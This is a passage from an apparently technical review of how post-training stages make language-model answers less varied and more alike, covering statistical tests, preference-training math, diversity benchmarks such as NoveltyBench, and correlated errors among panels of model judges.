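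5. Count how many of these averages are at least as high as the original, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the *p*-value.

The average over all possible swaps is exactly the similarity of unrelated answers in the matched set, so it serves as the test's reference level. With shared fractions of 0.1 and 0.3 and the same **u**, the original average would be 0.3 and the swapped averages would centre on 0.19. Swapping whole answers also avoids treating the pairs as independent. The test needs a reasonable number of questions, since five allow only 32 combinations of swaps. The same swaps can test the stronger version of the claim, using the difference between the hallucinated and correct averages.

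However, few questions may qualify. The base models that Simhi and colleagues tested got about 95% of questions either right in all six attempts or wrong in all six. The model also has some knowledge about the questions with mixed results, so a guess that doesn't depend on the question should matter least there.

A second version of the test can include questions the model never gets right. It compares answers to different questions of the same type, such as the founding dates of small festivals, using one answer per question. The labels are shuffled only among answers of the same type and similar length. The match is looser because the questions a model can answer may differ from those it can't in ways that grouping by type and length doesn't account for.

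*PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) provides suitable material for this version. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real names to build 62,411 names of nonexistent things, such as "Octave of Florian" for a holiday, and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of more than three billion documents. Any answer that gives information about one of these things must be hallucinated, so labelling is easy. Correct answers could come from questions about rare but real things of the same type. Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the nonexistent things 73.3% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 7.3%, so Llama would need about ten times as many questions to produce the same number of hallucinations.

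Many of the invented names share words, such as "Methods in" for conferences, and an answer usually repeats the name in the question. Two hallucinated answers could therefore score as similar only because they contain the same words from those names. To control for this, researchers could replace every name, invented or real, with a neutral placeholder before encoding the answers.

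## Where in training answers become more alike

Comparing a base model with the finished assistant, as Liu did with Qwen3-14B, can show that answers became more alike during post-training, but not at which stage. Post-training usually has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers and gets a score for each. If developers save a copy of the model after each stage, researchers can ask every copy the same questions and find the stage at which the answers become less varied.

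### Summaries of one post and of many

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how much answers vary, both within a single question and across questions. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) combines the last two stages. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and RL then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

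The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. For same-question similarity they compared the 16 summaries of one post, and for cross-question similarity they compared one summary from each post. Their main tests used LLaMA 7B, but the paper gives exact figures for OPT, an older family of models. Converted from distances to Sentence-BERT cosines, they are:

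| OPT model size | Same question, after SFT | Same question, after RLHF | Different questions, after SFT | Different questions, after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 350 million | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

RLHF made summaries of the same post far more alike. Its effect on similarity across posts was much smaller, and absent in the largest model. Kirk and colleagues regard the increase across posts, which also appeared in LLaMA 7B, as the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pulls answers to different inputs towards one style. The evidence is limited, and the change was far less extreme than in the wedding-party model. In the OPT models, using the reward model only to pick the best of many summaries from the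 SFT model, without any RL, produced about half of the average increase across posts. The same method produced no such increase with LLaMA 7B.

The comparison starts after SFT, so it can't show how SFT affected diversity. The researchers also tested models that follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences in diversity, possibly because their measures suit short texts better than long ones.

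Later studies of training stages have focused mostly on answers to the same prompt, so it is unclear which stage, if any, makes current models' answers to different questions more alike.

### Two routes from the same base model

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 from three training routes. The Think models write out their reasoning before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), and then RL. DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to RL. The table shows how much of the base model's same-question diversity each stage removed or restored, averaged over the 15 tasks.

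| Route | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up about equally narrow, but Think narrowed almost entirely at SFT, while Instruct narrowed a good deal at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. The SFT examples for Think came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while those for Instruct came from a broader mix of sources.

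This explanation is plausible, but the two routes aren't independent. SFT for Instruct started from the Think model after its SFT, so the 38% loss is the net result of a larger loss and a partial recovery. The recovery shows that more fine-tuning can restore some variety. The datasets also differ in content, including whether the examples contain reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of sources.

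The models with less varied answers were much better at most tasks. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, while the RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61%. On story prompts, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the base model's diversity, yet a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the diversity, but the judge model preferred its stories only about half the time.

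Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers also measured the diversity of the correct answers alone, which wouldn't have fallen if training had only removed errors. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the total drop remained among correct answers. The figure was 57% to 64% on maths and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. A model's answers can also agree on an error. On TruthfulQA, the questions about popular misconceptions, every model was less accurate when the researchers took the most common of its 16 answers than when they took its single most likely answer.

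The paper also concludes that the Think models don't regain diversity on any task when they skip their reasoning, but its figures for summaries don't fit this. For Reddit posts, the average distance between the final Think model's summaries rose from 0.161 to 0.323 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.353. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, but the quality of these summaries fell sharply, so much of the extra variety may have come from bad summaries. On most other tasks the change was small, as the paper reports.

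All of these figures are for answers to the same prompt. The researchers could have calculated cross-question similarity at every stage from the answers they already had, but they didn't report it.

### How much is left for preference training to do

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, followed two model families through the same training stages, using the 100 open-ended prompts from *Artificial Hivemind*. Each version answered each prompt 50 times, and the encoder was again text-embedding-3-small. The table gives the average cosine similarity between answers to the same question.

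| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that convergence is already well established after SFT and that the later stages add only modestly to it. This describes Olmo well but is less convincing for Tulu. After SFT, the Tulu models were at or just above the 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for answers expressing different ideas, and DPO added almost all of the excess over that range. The range comes from other models' answers, so it may not fit Tulu exactly, but the contrast with Olmo is large. The contrast also agrees with Karouzos and colleagues' main finding that the stage with the largest loss of diversity differs between training routes.

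The prompts with the most similar answers after SFT were mostly the same ones after DPO and RL, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99. Later training seems to raise similarity without changing which prompts are affected. However, some prompts allow fewer good answers, and those would rank high at every stage anyway.

The result also depends on which kind of variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

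### How a 60% preference becomes a 98% habit

Preference training can make a model almost always give an answer that raters only mildly prefer. In the simplest case, a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model starts by giving each half the time, and 60% of raters prefer A.

The first step is to turn the raters' choices into rewards. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the share of raters who prefer A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

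share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]))

For a share of 0.6, the difference is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Training then looks for the probability *q* of giving answer A that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

*q* *r*(A) + (1 − *q*) *r*(B) − β [*q* log(*q*/0.5) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/0.5)]

The part in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β is the weight of the penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *q* is zero:

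*r*(A) − *r*(B) − β log(*q*/(1 − *q*)) = 0

and therefore

*q*/(1 − *q*) = exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the model gives answer A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters prefer B. Two of its answers agree about 97% of the time, up from 50% before training. With β = 1, the model would have given A 60% of the time, matching the raters, and with β = 0.05, it would have given A 99.97% of the time.

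For any number of answers, the best policy has the form that Skobelev and colleagues give in their review of earlier work:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

Here π₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of answer *y*, and ∝ means "proportional to". DPO aims at the same kind of policy. If two answers have equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This may help explain why RL-Zero kept so much diversity, because a reward based only on correctness gives all correct answers the same score.

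The formula describes only the optimum, not how a model gets there, so real training doesn't always follow it. Under the formula, a heavier penalty should preserve more variety, but Kirk and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 and found that heavier penalties reduced the variety of summaries of the same post and generally made the summaries worse. We therefore can't conclude from the formula alone that a slight preference caused the collapse in a given model, even though it shows that one is enough to do so.

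RL can also reduce variety on questions where it hasn't found a rewarded answer. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that has concentrated on one answer to the problems it can solve also gives fewer different answers than the base model to the problems it can't. Variety is still measured one question at a time here, but training on some questions has changed the answers to others. Since all of the answers to an unsolved problem are wrong, this loss of variety would also make errors harder to detect by checking whether answers disagree.

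### Raters who like familiar text

One possible reason raters would prefer A in the two-answer example is typicality bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) use this term in *Verbalized Sampling*, where they argue that people systematically favour familiar text. They tested this on datasets of human preferences. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary of the result, raters tend to favour answers that a base model gives a higher probability, even when the competing answers are equally correct. A reward model that learned the raters' preferences perfectly would therefore learn this bias as well.

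The formula for the best policy shows how the bias would affect variety. Suppose that all the answers to a question are equally good, but raters give each one a bonus of α log π₀(*y*), which is higher for more typical answers. Substituting this for the reward gives

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*)^(1 + α/β)

This is the same rule as for lowering the temperature, applied to whole answers instead of single tokens. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent is 2, as it is at a temperature of 0.5. Even a weak bias can be enough, because its effect depends on its size relative to the penalty weight.

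*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a remedy that needs no further training. The user asks the model for several answers and a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, and software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Even a model that nearly always starts with the same joke must produce four others.

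It is less clear that the stated probabilities help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared Verbalized Sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once, and measured how much of the range of answers each covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 92.8% for GPT-4o and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. A plain request in a format matching the original prompt's covered slightly less than that prompt, at 76.3% for GPT-4o and 83.0% for Llama. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking for a list. These tests don't compare either method with asking for one answer at a time, so they don't contradict the claim that Verbalized Sampling increases variety.

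### The chat template as a trigger

Software normally wraps a user's message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare text. The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, continuing stories and suggesting books. Answers to bare text were more varied in 41 of the 45 comparisons. Removing the template doubled the average distance between Llama 3 8B's continuations of short everyday stories, from 0.19 to 0.38. In another test, 1,024 news headlines written with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those from bare text also covered sports, health and politics.

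The exact markers weren't very important, since replacing them with meaningless ones in the same layout increased variety only modestly. Answers were more varied with plain user and assistant labels than with the full template, but still much less varied than with bare text. The template also made the model's tokens more predictable early in the answer, which would commit the answer to a topic sooner.

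The model's weights were the same in every condition, so the template can't have originally caused the narrowing. Training probably teaches the model a narrow way of answering after the template's markers, and leaving the template out partly avoids triggering it. But Yun and colleagues found that models do worse on maths and on following precise instructions when the format differs from the one used in training, as it does when the template is left out. Some of the extra variety could also come from text that doesn't answer the request very well.

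### Was the river already there?

Fortier and colleagues trace the convergence back further, to pretraining. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the topics or images under study. The model then wrote 100 metaphors on each of five topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope). On average, a topic's most common image, such as a river for time, appeared in 39% of its metaphors.

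The researchers then added one more example per topic to the training data and repeated the test. When the example used the image the model already favoured, that image rose to between 48% and 92% of the metaphors, depending on the topic. An example with the sixth most common image had little effect, leaving that image at 1% to 12%. An example with a food image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. The researchers conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it.

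That conclusion is too strong. In a further test, the model did learn to compare time to food when the training data contained five to seven copies of the example, and a real SFT dataset has far more than seven similar examples. The single-example test is good evidence only that a model picks up familiar images more easily than strange ones.

The researchers also tested three base models directly. Given only the start of a sentence, "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the models usually gave varied completions. Adding "Sure! Happy to help." in front made the completions more alike. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of its completions, while Olmo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. For the other topics, the most common image made up between 16% and 56% of the metaphors.

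So a base model can converge without post-training, but this depends heavily on the prompt. When Llama's prompt included three well-known metaphors as examples, 82% of its metaphors for time compared it to a river. With three less conventional examples, the share fell to 27%, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other images. Pretraining data may also contain chatbot conversations, as Fortier and colleagues suggest for Qwen3. If so, some of the convergence in base models could come from earlier chatbots' post-training.

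Post-training can also change which answer is most common. The base version of Olmo 3 7B most often compared time to a thief, but all three sample answers that the paper prints from the post-trained versions compare it to a river. The base model's most common image doesn't always stay that way after post-training. Based on this evidence, I think pretraining gives a model several likely answers, and post-training affects which of them is most common and how often it appears in response to an ordinary request. All five topics are metaphors, however, so this may not hold for other kinds of answer.

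### Fine-tuning towards a target

In September 2026, Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT makes answers more alike even when the training examples are varied. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. For each question and demographic group, they divided the probability that two of the model's answers match by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as the people's, and a ratio of 2 means they have half as many effective choices as the people's.

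Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on roughly 3,000 examples, the medians for all four models on all three surveys were within 10% of 1 and stayed there. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets could move the median further from 1. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but its median on one survey rose to 2.22 before falling again.

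The correction also reduced variety where models had more of it than people. On programming problems, the researchers compared how much program structure varied in the models' answers and in people's submissions. The two Qwen models' programs were more varied than people's, and the two Gemma models' programs were less varied. Fine-tuning on human programs moved all four medians closer to 1.

A theorem in the paper explains why this should happen. For any measure of similarity between 0 and 1, the gap between the model's average same-question similarity and the target's is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap can't exceed 0.1. The guarantee is much weaker for long answers, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives a divergence of 2 and a bound of √2, which is useless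 because the gap can't exceed 1 anyway.

These results fit with the large loss of variety during SFT in the Think models. SFT moves the variety of a model's answers towards that of its training examples, so examples from thousands of people can make answers more varied, while examples from two chatbots can make them less varied. This also helps reconcile the survey results with the metaphor tests of Fortier and colleagues, in which a single unusual example did not change the model's habits but several copies did.

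A model can have a ratio of 1 on every question and still differ from people in how similar its answers are across questions. Suppose that 80% of people agree with half of the statements in a survey and 20% agree with the other half. Two people's answers to the same statement would match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68), and so would two answers from a model that agrees with every statement 80% of the time. But the model's answers to two different statements would also match 68% of the time, while people's would match only about 50% of the time. A model that reproduced the distribution of people's answers to each statement would match people both on the same statement and across statements.

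## Judging the quality of answers that are alike

Most tests of quality score answers one at a time. If a model gives several answers, evaluators average the scores. This average doesn't reflect how alike the answers are, so a model can lose nearly all its variety without lowering it. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two recent conferences in *NoveltyBench* and found that over 90% judged models on a single answer or the best of several.

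### Ten ideas, or one idea ten times

Suppose two models each suggest a name for a café ten times, and a judge gives every suggestion 8 out of 10. The first model offers ten different names, and the second offers "The Daily Grind" every time. Both average 8, and they are equally good for an owner who will take the first suggestion. But if each name independently has a 30% chance of appealing to the owner, the first model has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of offering at least one that does, compared with 30% for the second.

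Real models show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) scored the changes that models proposed while running research projects. Value scores, based on which changes survived, ranged only from 0.22 to 0.28, while scores for how broadly the ideas explored the research problem ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5.5 to 0.48 for Kimi K3. A count of exact repeats would not have shown most of this difference in breadth, since nearly all the ideas were new in their details.

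Repetition can also build up over many requests. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), gpt-5-mini produced ideas in batches of five with no memory of earlier batches. Within 60 batches, the average distance from a new idea to the closest earlier one fell from 1.0 to about 0.20. Some of that fall is unavoidable, because a bigger pool is more likely to contain a near match. But the number of clusters also stopped growing after about 60 batches, so later batches added no new kinds of idea. A judge that scores each idea separately could miss this repetition and rate the hundredth batch as highly as the first.

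### Counting answers worth having

NoveltyBench combines quality and variety in one score. It has 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. The researchers wrote 100 of them and took the other 1,000 from real chatbot conversations. Each model answers each prompt ten times at temperature 1.

Two answers count as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on them. To find the distinct count, the software compares each new answer with a random member of every existing group, starts a new group if the answer matches none of them, and then counts the groups.

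The second measure, utility, also includes quality. It models a user who reads the answers in order and asks for another with probability *p*, called patience. The benchmark sets *p* to 0.8.

utility = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*ᵏ) × Σᵢ *p*ⁱ⁻¹ *u*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

Here *k* is the number of answers, *u*ᵢ is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *d*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The model that gives ten different café names gets a utility of 8, while the model that repeats one name gets 0.224 × 8, or about 1.8, because only its first answer counts.

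| Model | Distinct answers in ten | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.20 | 3.39 |

Smaller models gave more distinct answers, but that didn't always make them more useful. The smallest Gemma model scored higher than a larger Gemma model on both distinct count and utility. The smallest Llama model had the highest distinct count of all 20 models tested, but its utility was lower than the largest Llama model's because so many of its answers were poor.

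The classifier's errors probably distort the low counts. Zhang and colleagues give its accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. If it wrongly separated equivalent answers 20% of the time, with independent errors, a model that expressed one idea ten times would average about 2.0 distinct answers instead of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may therefore be closer to complete repetition than its count of 2.76 suggests.

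To compare the models with people, eight of the researchers each answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than eight answers from Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Pro. Asking a model for a different answer while its earlier ones were still in the conversation made its answers roughly as varied as the human ones. However, this compares eight people with one model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that one person asked repeatedly for the best car would probably keep naming the same one.

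These scores are old: the official NoveltyBench leaderboard has no entries after March 2025, so it covers none of today's leading models. Researchers still use the benchmark. *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture* (2026) reports that PRISM, a method that wraps around an existing model, raised GPT-4o-mini's distinct count by 28%. But GPT-4o-mini is an older model, and the result doesn't show how varied newer models' answers are without such a method.

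### Variety among good answers only

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* that variety has little value if the answers are unusable. They define effective semantic diversity as the number of valid answers that differ in meaning, divided by the total number of answers. If a model gives 32 answers, 20 are valid, and 12 of those differ in meaning, its score is 12/32, or 0.375.

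They tested this on 108 programming tasks that described the input but left the program's purpose open. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same output on every test. These checks need no embeddings or model judges, but a valid program can still do nothing useful. For 100 story prompts, GPT-4.1 mini rated quality and similarity instead.

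The table compares models after SFT with related models that also had preference training. The figures are effect sizes, measured in standard deviations. A positive figure means the preference-tuned models scored higher.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |

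Preference training made answers more alike by the usual measure but more diverse by the new one. An invented example shows how both can be true. An SFT model and a preference-tuned model each write 32 programs. The SFT model writes 10 valid programs, 9 of them distinct, and the preference-tuned model writes 24, 15 of them distinct. The preference-tuned model repeats itself more among its valid programs, but it gives the user six more distinct ones to choose from. Shypula and colleagues likewise found that, among valid programs, preference-tuned models had more duplicates than SFT models.

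The programming result has a possible flaw. To compare sets with different numbers of valid programs, the researchers also defined a pairwise score, which is 0 if both programs are invalid or if both are valid and equivalent, and 1 otherwise. As printed, this rule counts a valid program and an invalid one as a diverse pair. A model that wrote the same valid program 16 times and 16 invalid programs would score 0.52, while a model that wrote the same valid program all 32 times would score 0. If the researchers' code follows this rule, part of the gain for programs may come from the mix of valid and invalid ones. The formula for stories avoids this problem because it multiplies dissimilarity by the quality of both answers. The gain for stories was also larger.

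Zhang and colleagues suspect that alignment training narrows the range of answers, while Shypula and colleagues find that it increases the variety of usable ones. Much of the disagreement comes from which models they compared. In NoveltyBench, Zhang and colleagues tested only models that already had alignment training, most of which can write a usable answer. Shypula and colleagues included base and SFT models that often failed to, so training could add many usable answers by improving quality. Once nearly every answer is usable, further training can't add many more, and any extra repetition is a loss to the user.

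Even a count of valid answers doesn't fully measure quality. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) warns that a distinct solution can pass its checks and still be risky or expensive, and recommends reporting correctness, invalid answers and costs alongside the count.

### What 25 raters thought

All these measures depend on a judge of quality, usually another model. To check such judges, *Artificial Hivemind* collected human ratings of answers to 50 of the open-ended prompts. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 10 pairs of answers, which gave 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. Many preference datasets have only about three labels per item, too few to distinguish an answer that everyone finds average from one that half the raters love and half dislike.

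Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges, including GPT-4o. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to an answer. All three kinds of score matched the human ratings less closely when the answers were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed. The researchers worry that a reward model will score two equally good answers differently, and that training will then favour one of them. This concern is reasonable because preference training can turn even a small difference in reward into a near-certain choice.

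The drop in correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Correlations fall when the range of scores shrinks, even if the judge is just as good. For example, if a judge's scores correlate with human ratings at 0.6 over all answers, the correlation would fall to about 0.35 in a subset where the human ratings have half the standard deviation, assuming a linear relationship with constant noise.

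The same problem affects the disputed answers. If ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average is always 3, so the most disputed answers have similar averages. Some of these subsets were also tiny. The strictest one for single answers contained the most disputed 2%, or 15 of the 750. The ratings show that people often disagree about open-ended answers, but not how much of the drop reflects poor judgement by the models.

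### When ten scores are worth one

Repetition also makes an average less informative than the number of scores suggests. Suppose that *n* scores each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ. Adding up the variances and covariances gives

variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

The average of *m* independent scores would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of scores:

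*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten scores correlated at 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (10/8.2). Adding more scores hardly helps, because the equivalent number, *m*, cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

For example, an evaluation might ask 100 questions ten times each and score all 1,000 answers. If scores on the same question correlate at 0.8, the 1,000 scores give an estimate of how the model does on questions of this kind that is only about as precise as one from 122 independent scores. Asking 1,000 different questions once each would give a much more precise estimate. The repeated answers still help measure how the model does on those particular 100 questions, and they are necessary for measuring how similar answers to the same question are.

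In this formula, ρ is the correlation between scores, which can be very different from the cosine similarity between embeddings. Two sentences that differ only in a date can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even if one is right and the other is wrong. Two jokes with little in common may get similar scores because the judge is lenient on that prompt. Researchers therefore have to calculate ρ from the scores themselves, across many questions.

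### Models that are wrong together

The same formula applies when several models judge one answer. Their agreement is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs agreed 60% of the time among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random wrong choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

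Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because question writers include wrong options meant to be tempting. Also, if an answer key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly are counted as agreeing on an error. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so bad keys would account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The figures therefore don't show that shared training caused all of the agreement.

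When one model, the judge, grades another using its own answers as the key, errors the two share distort the scores. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, with 55 that both get right. Both are then wrong on 15. If they choose the same wrong option on a third of those, the judge marks 55 + 5 = 60 of the weaker model's answers as correct, which matches its true score. If they choose the same wrong option on 60% of them, the judge marks 64 as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges generally overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

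### Panels of judges

A panel of judges may be little more accurate than its best member. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

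Some of those errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth slightly more, about 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth four to six votes, but this comparison favours the humans because their labels came from the same pool of people that set the correct answers. Still, the panel of nine models has few effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.9.

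Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. The table shows the results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, and 300 pairs from a safety dataset.

| Panel | Effective judges, RewardBench | Majority accuracy, RewardBench | Effective judges, safety | Majority accuracy, safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
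| Five small open models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six leading and five small models | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

The three leading models were each right 91% to 93% of the time on RewardBench, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges there from 1.9 to 3.8 and the majority's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The majority of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was still more accurate, at 93.3%. On the safety pairs, where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate. The effective number measures only how independent the votes are, so it shouldn't be the only basis for choosing a panel.

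Treating correlated votes as independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. The main panel used five small open models with two prompts each, and its ten votes were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. On samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once. In 28% of the samples, only the first test was significant, though for mathematics the figure was at most 2%. The preferred answers were better according to RewardBench's labels, so the extra findings weren't necessarily false, but the first test overstated their certainty. Counting votes separately could also produce a significant difference between two equally good models.

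Choosing judges from different companies is only a partial remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

shared error = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with ρ still at 0.36, reduces it to 6.8%, so a more accurate checker can help more than a less similar one.

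Gorbett and colleagues used two types of probe to read the models' judgements from their internal activations. With one type, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the same pairing also lowered ρ, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

High error correlations need to be compared with a suitable reference level. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 reported elsewhere for people. By the formula, three such forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, coded 1 or 0, and the outcome is the same for all three models. If forecasters independently picked numbers near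 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, their errors would still correlate at about 0.96 when half the events happened. The models may well share biases, but to infer that from the 0.77 correlation, we would need human forecasts on the same questions, scored the same way.

### When answers should agree

Agreement is desirable when a question has a settled answer. A model should give the same boiling point for ethanol every time, and the same basic advice to anyone who asks what to do about a gas leak. The wording of the advice can vary, but a different instruction on every tenth request would be dangerous. Consistency only helps if the answer is right, and detectors that look for disagreement between answers miss repeated errors.

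Good advice can be too uniform across questions. "See a doctor" may be right for chest pain, but a model that gives the same reply about a paper cut isn't adapting its answer to the question. Safety advice should therefore have high similarity among answers to the same question and low similarity across different questions, after accounting for the shared topic and necessary warnings.

Variety is essential when a user asks for a random choice. In Zhang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o rolled an imaginary 20-sided die five times and got 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13. Five rolls of a fair die would fall within such a narrow range only about 1% of the time. Variety also matters in brainstorming, where a repeated idea adds nothing.

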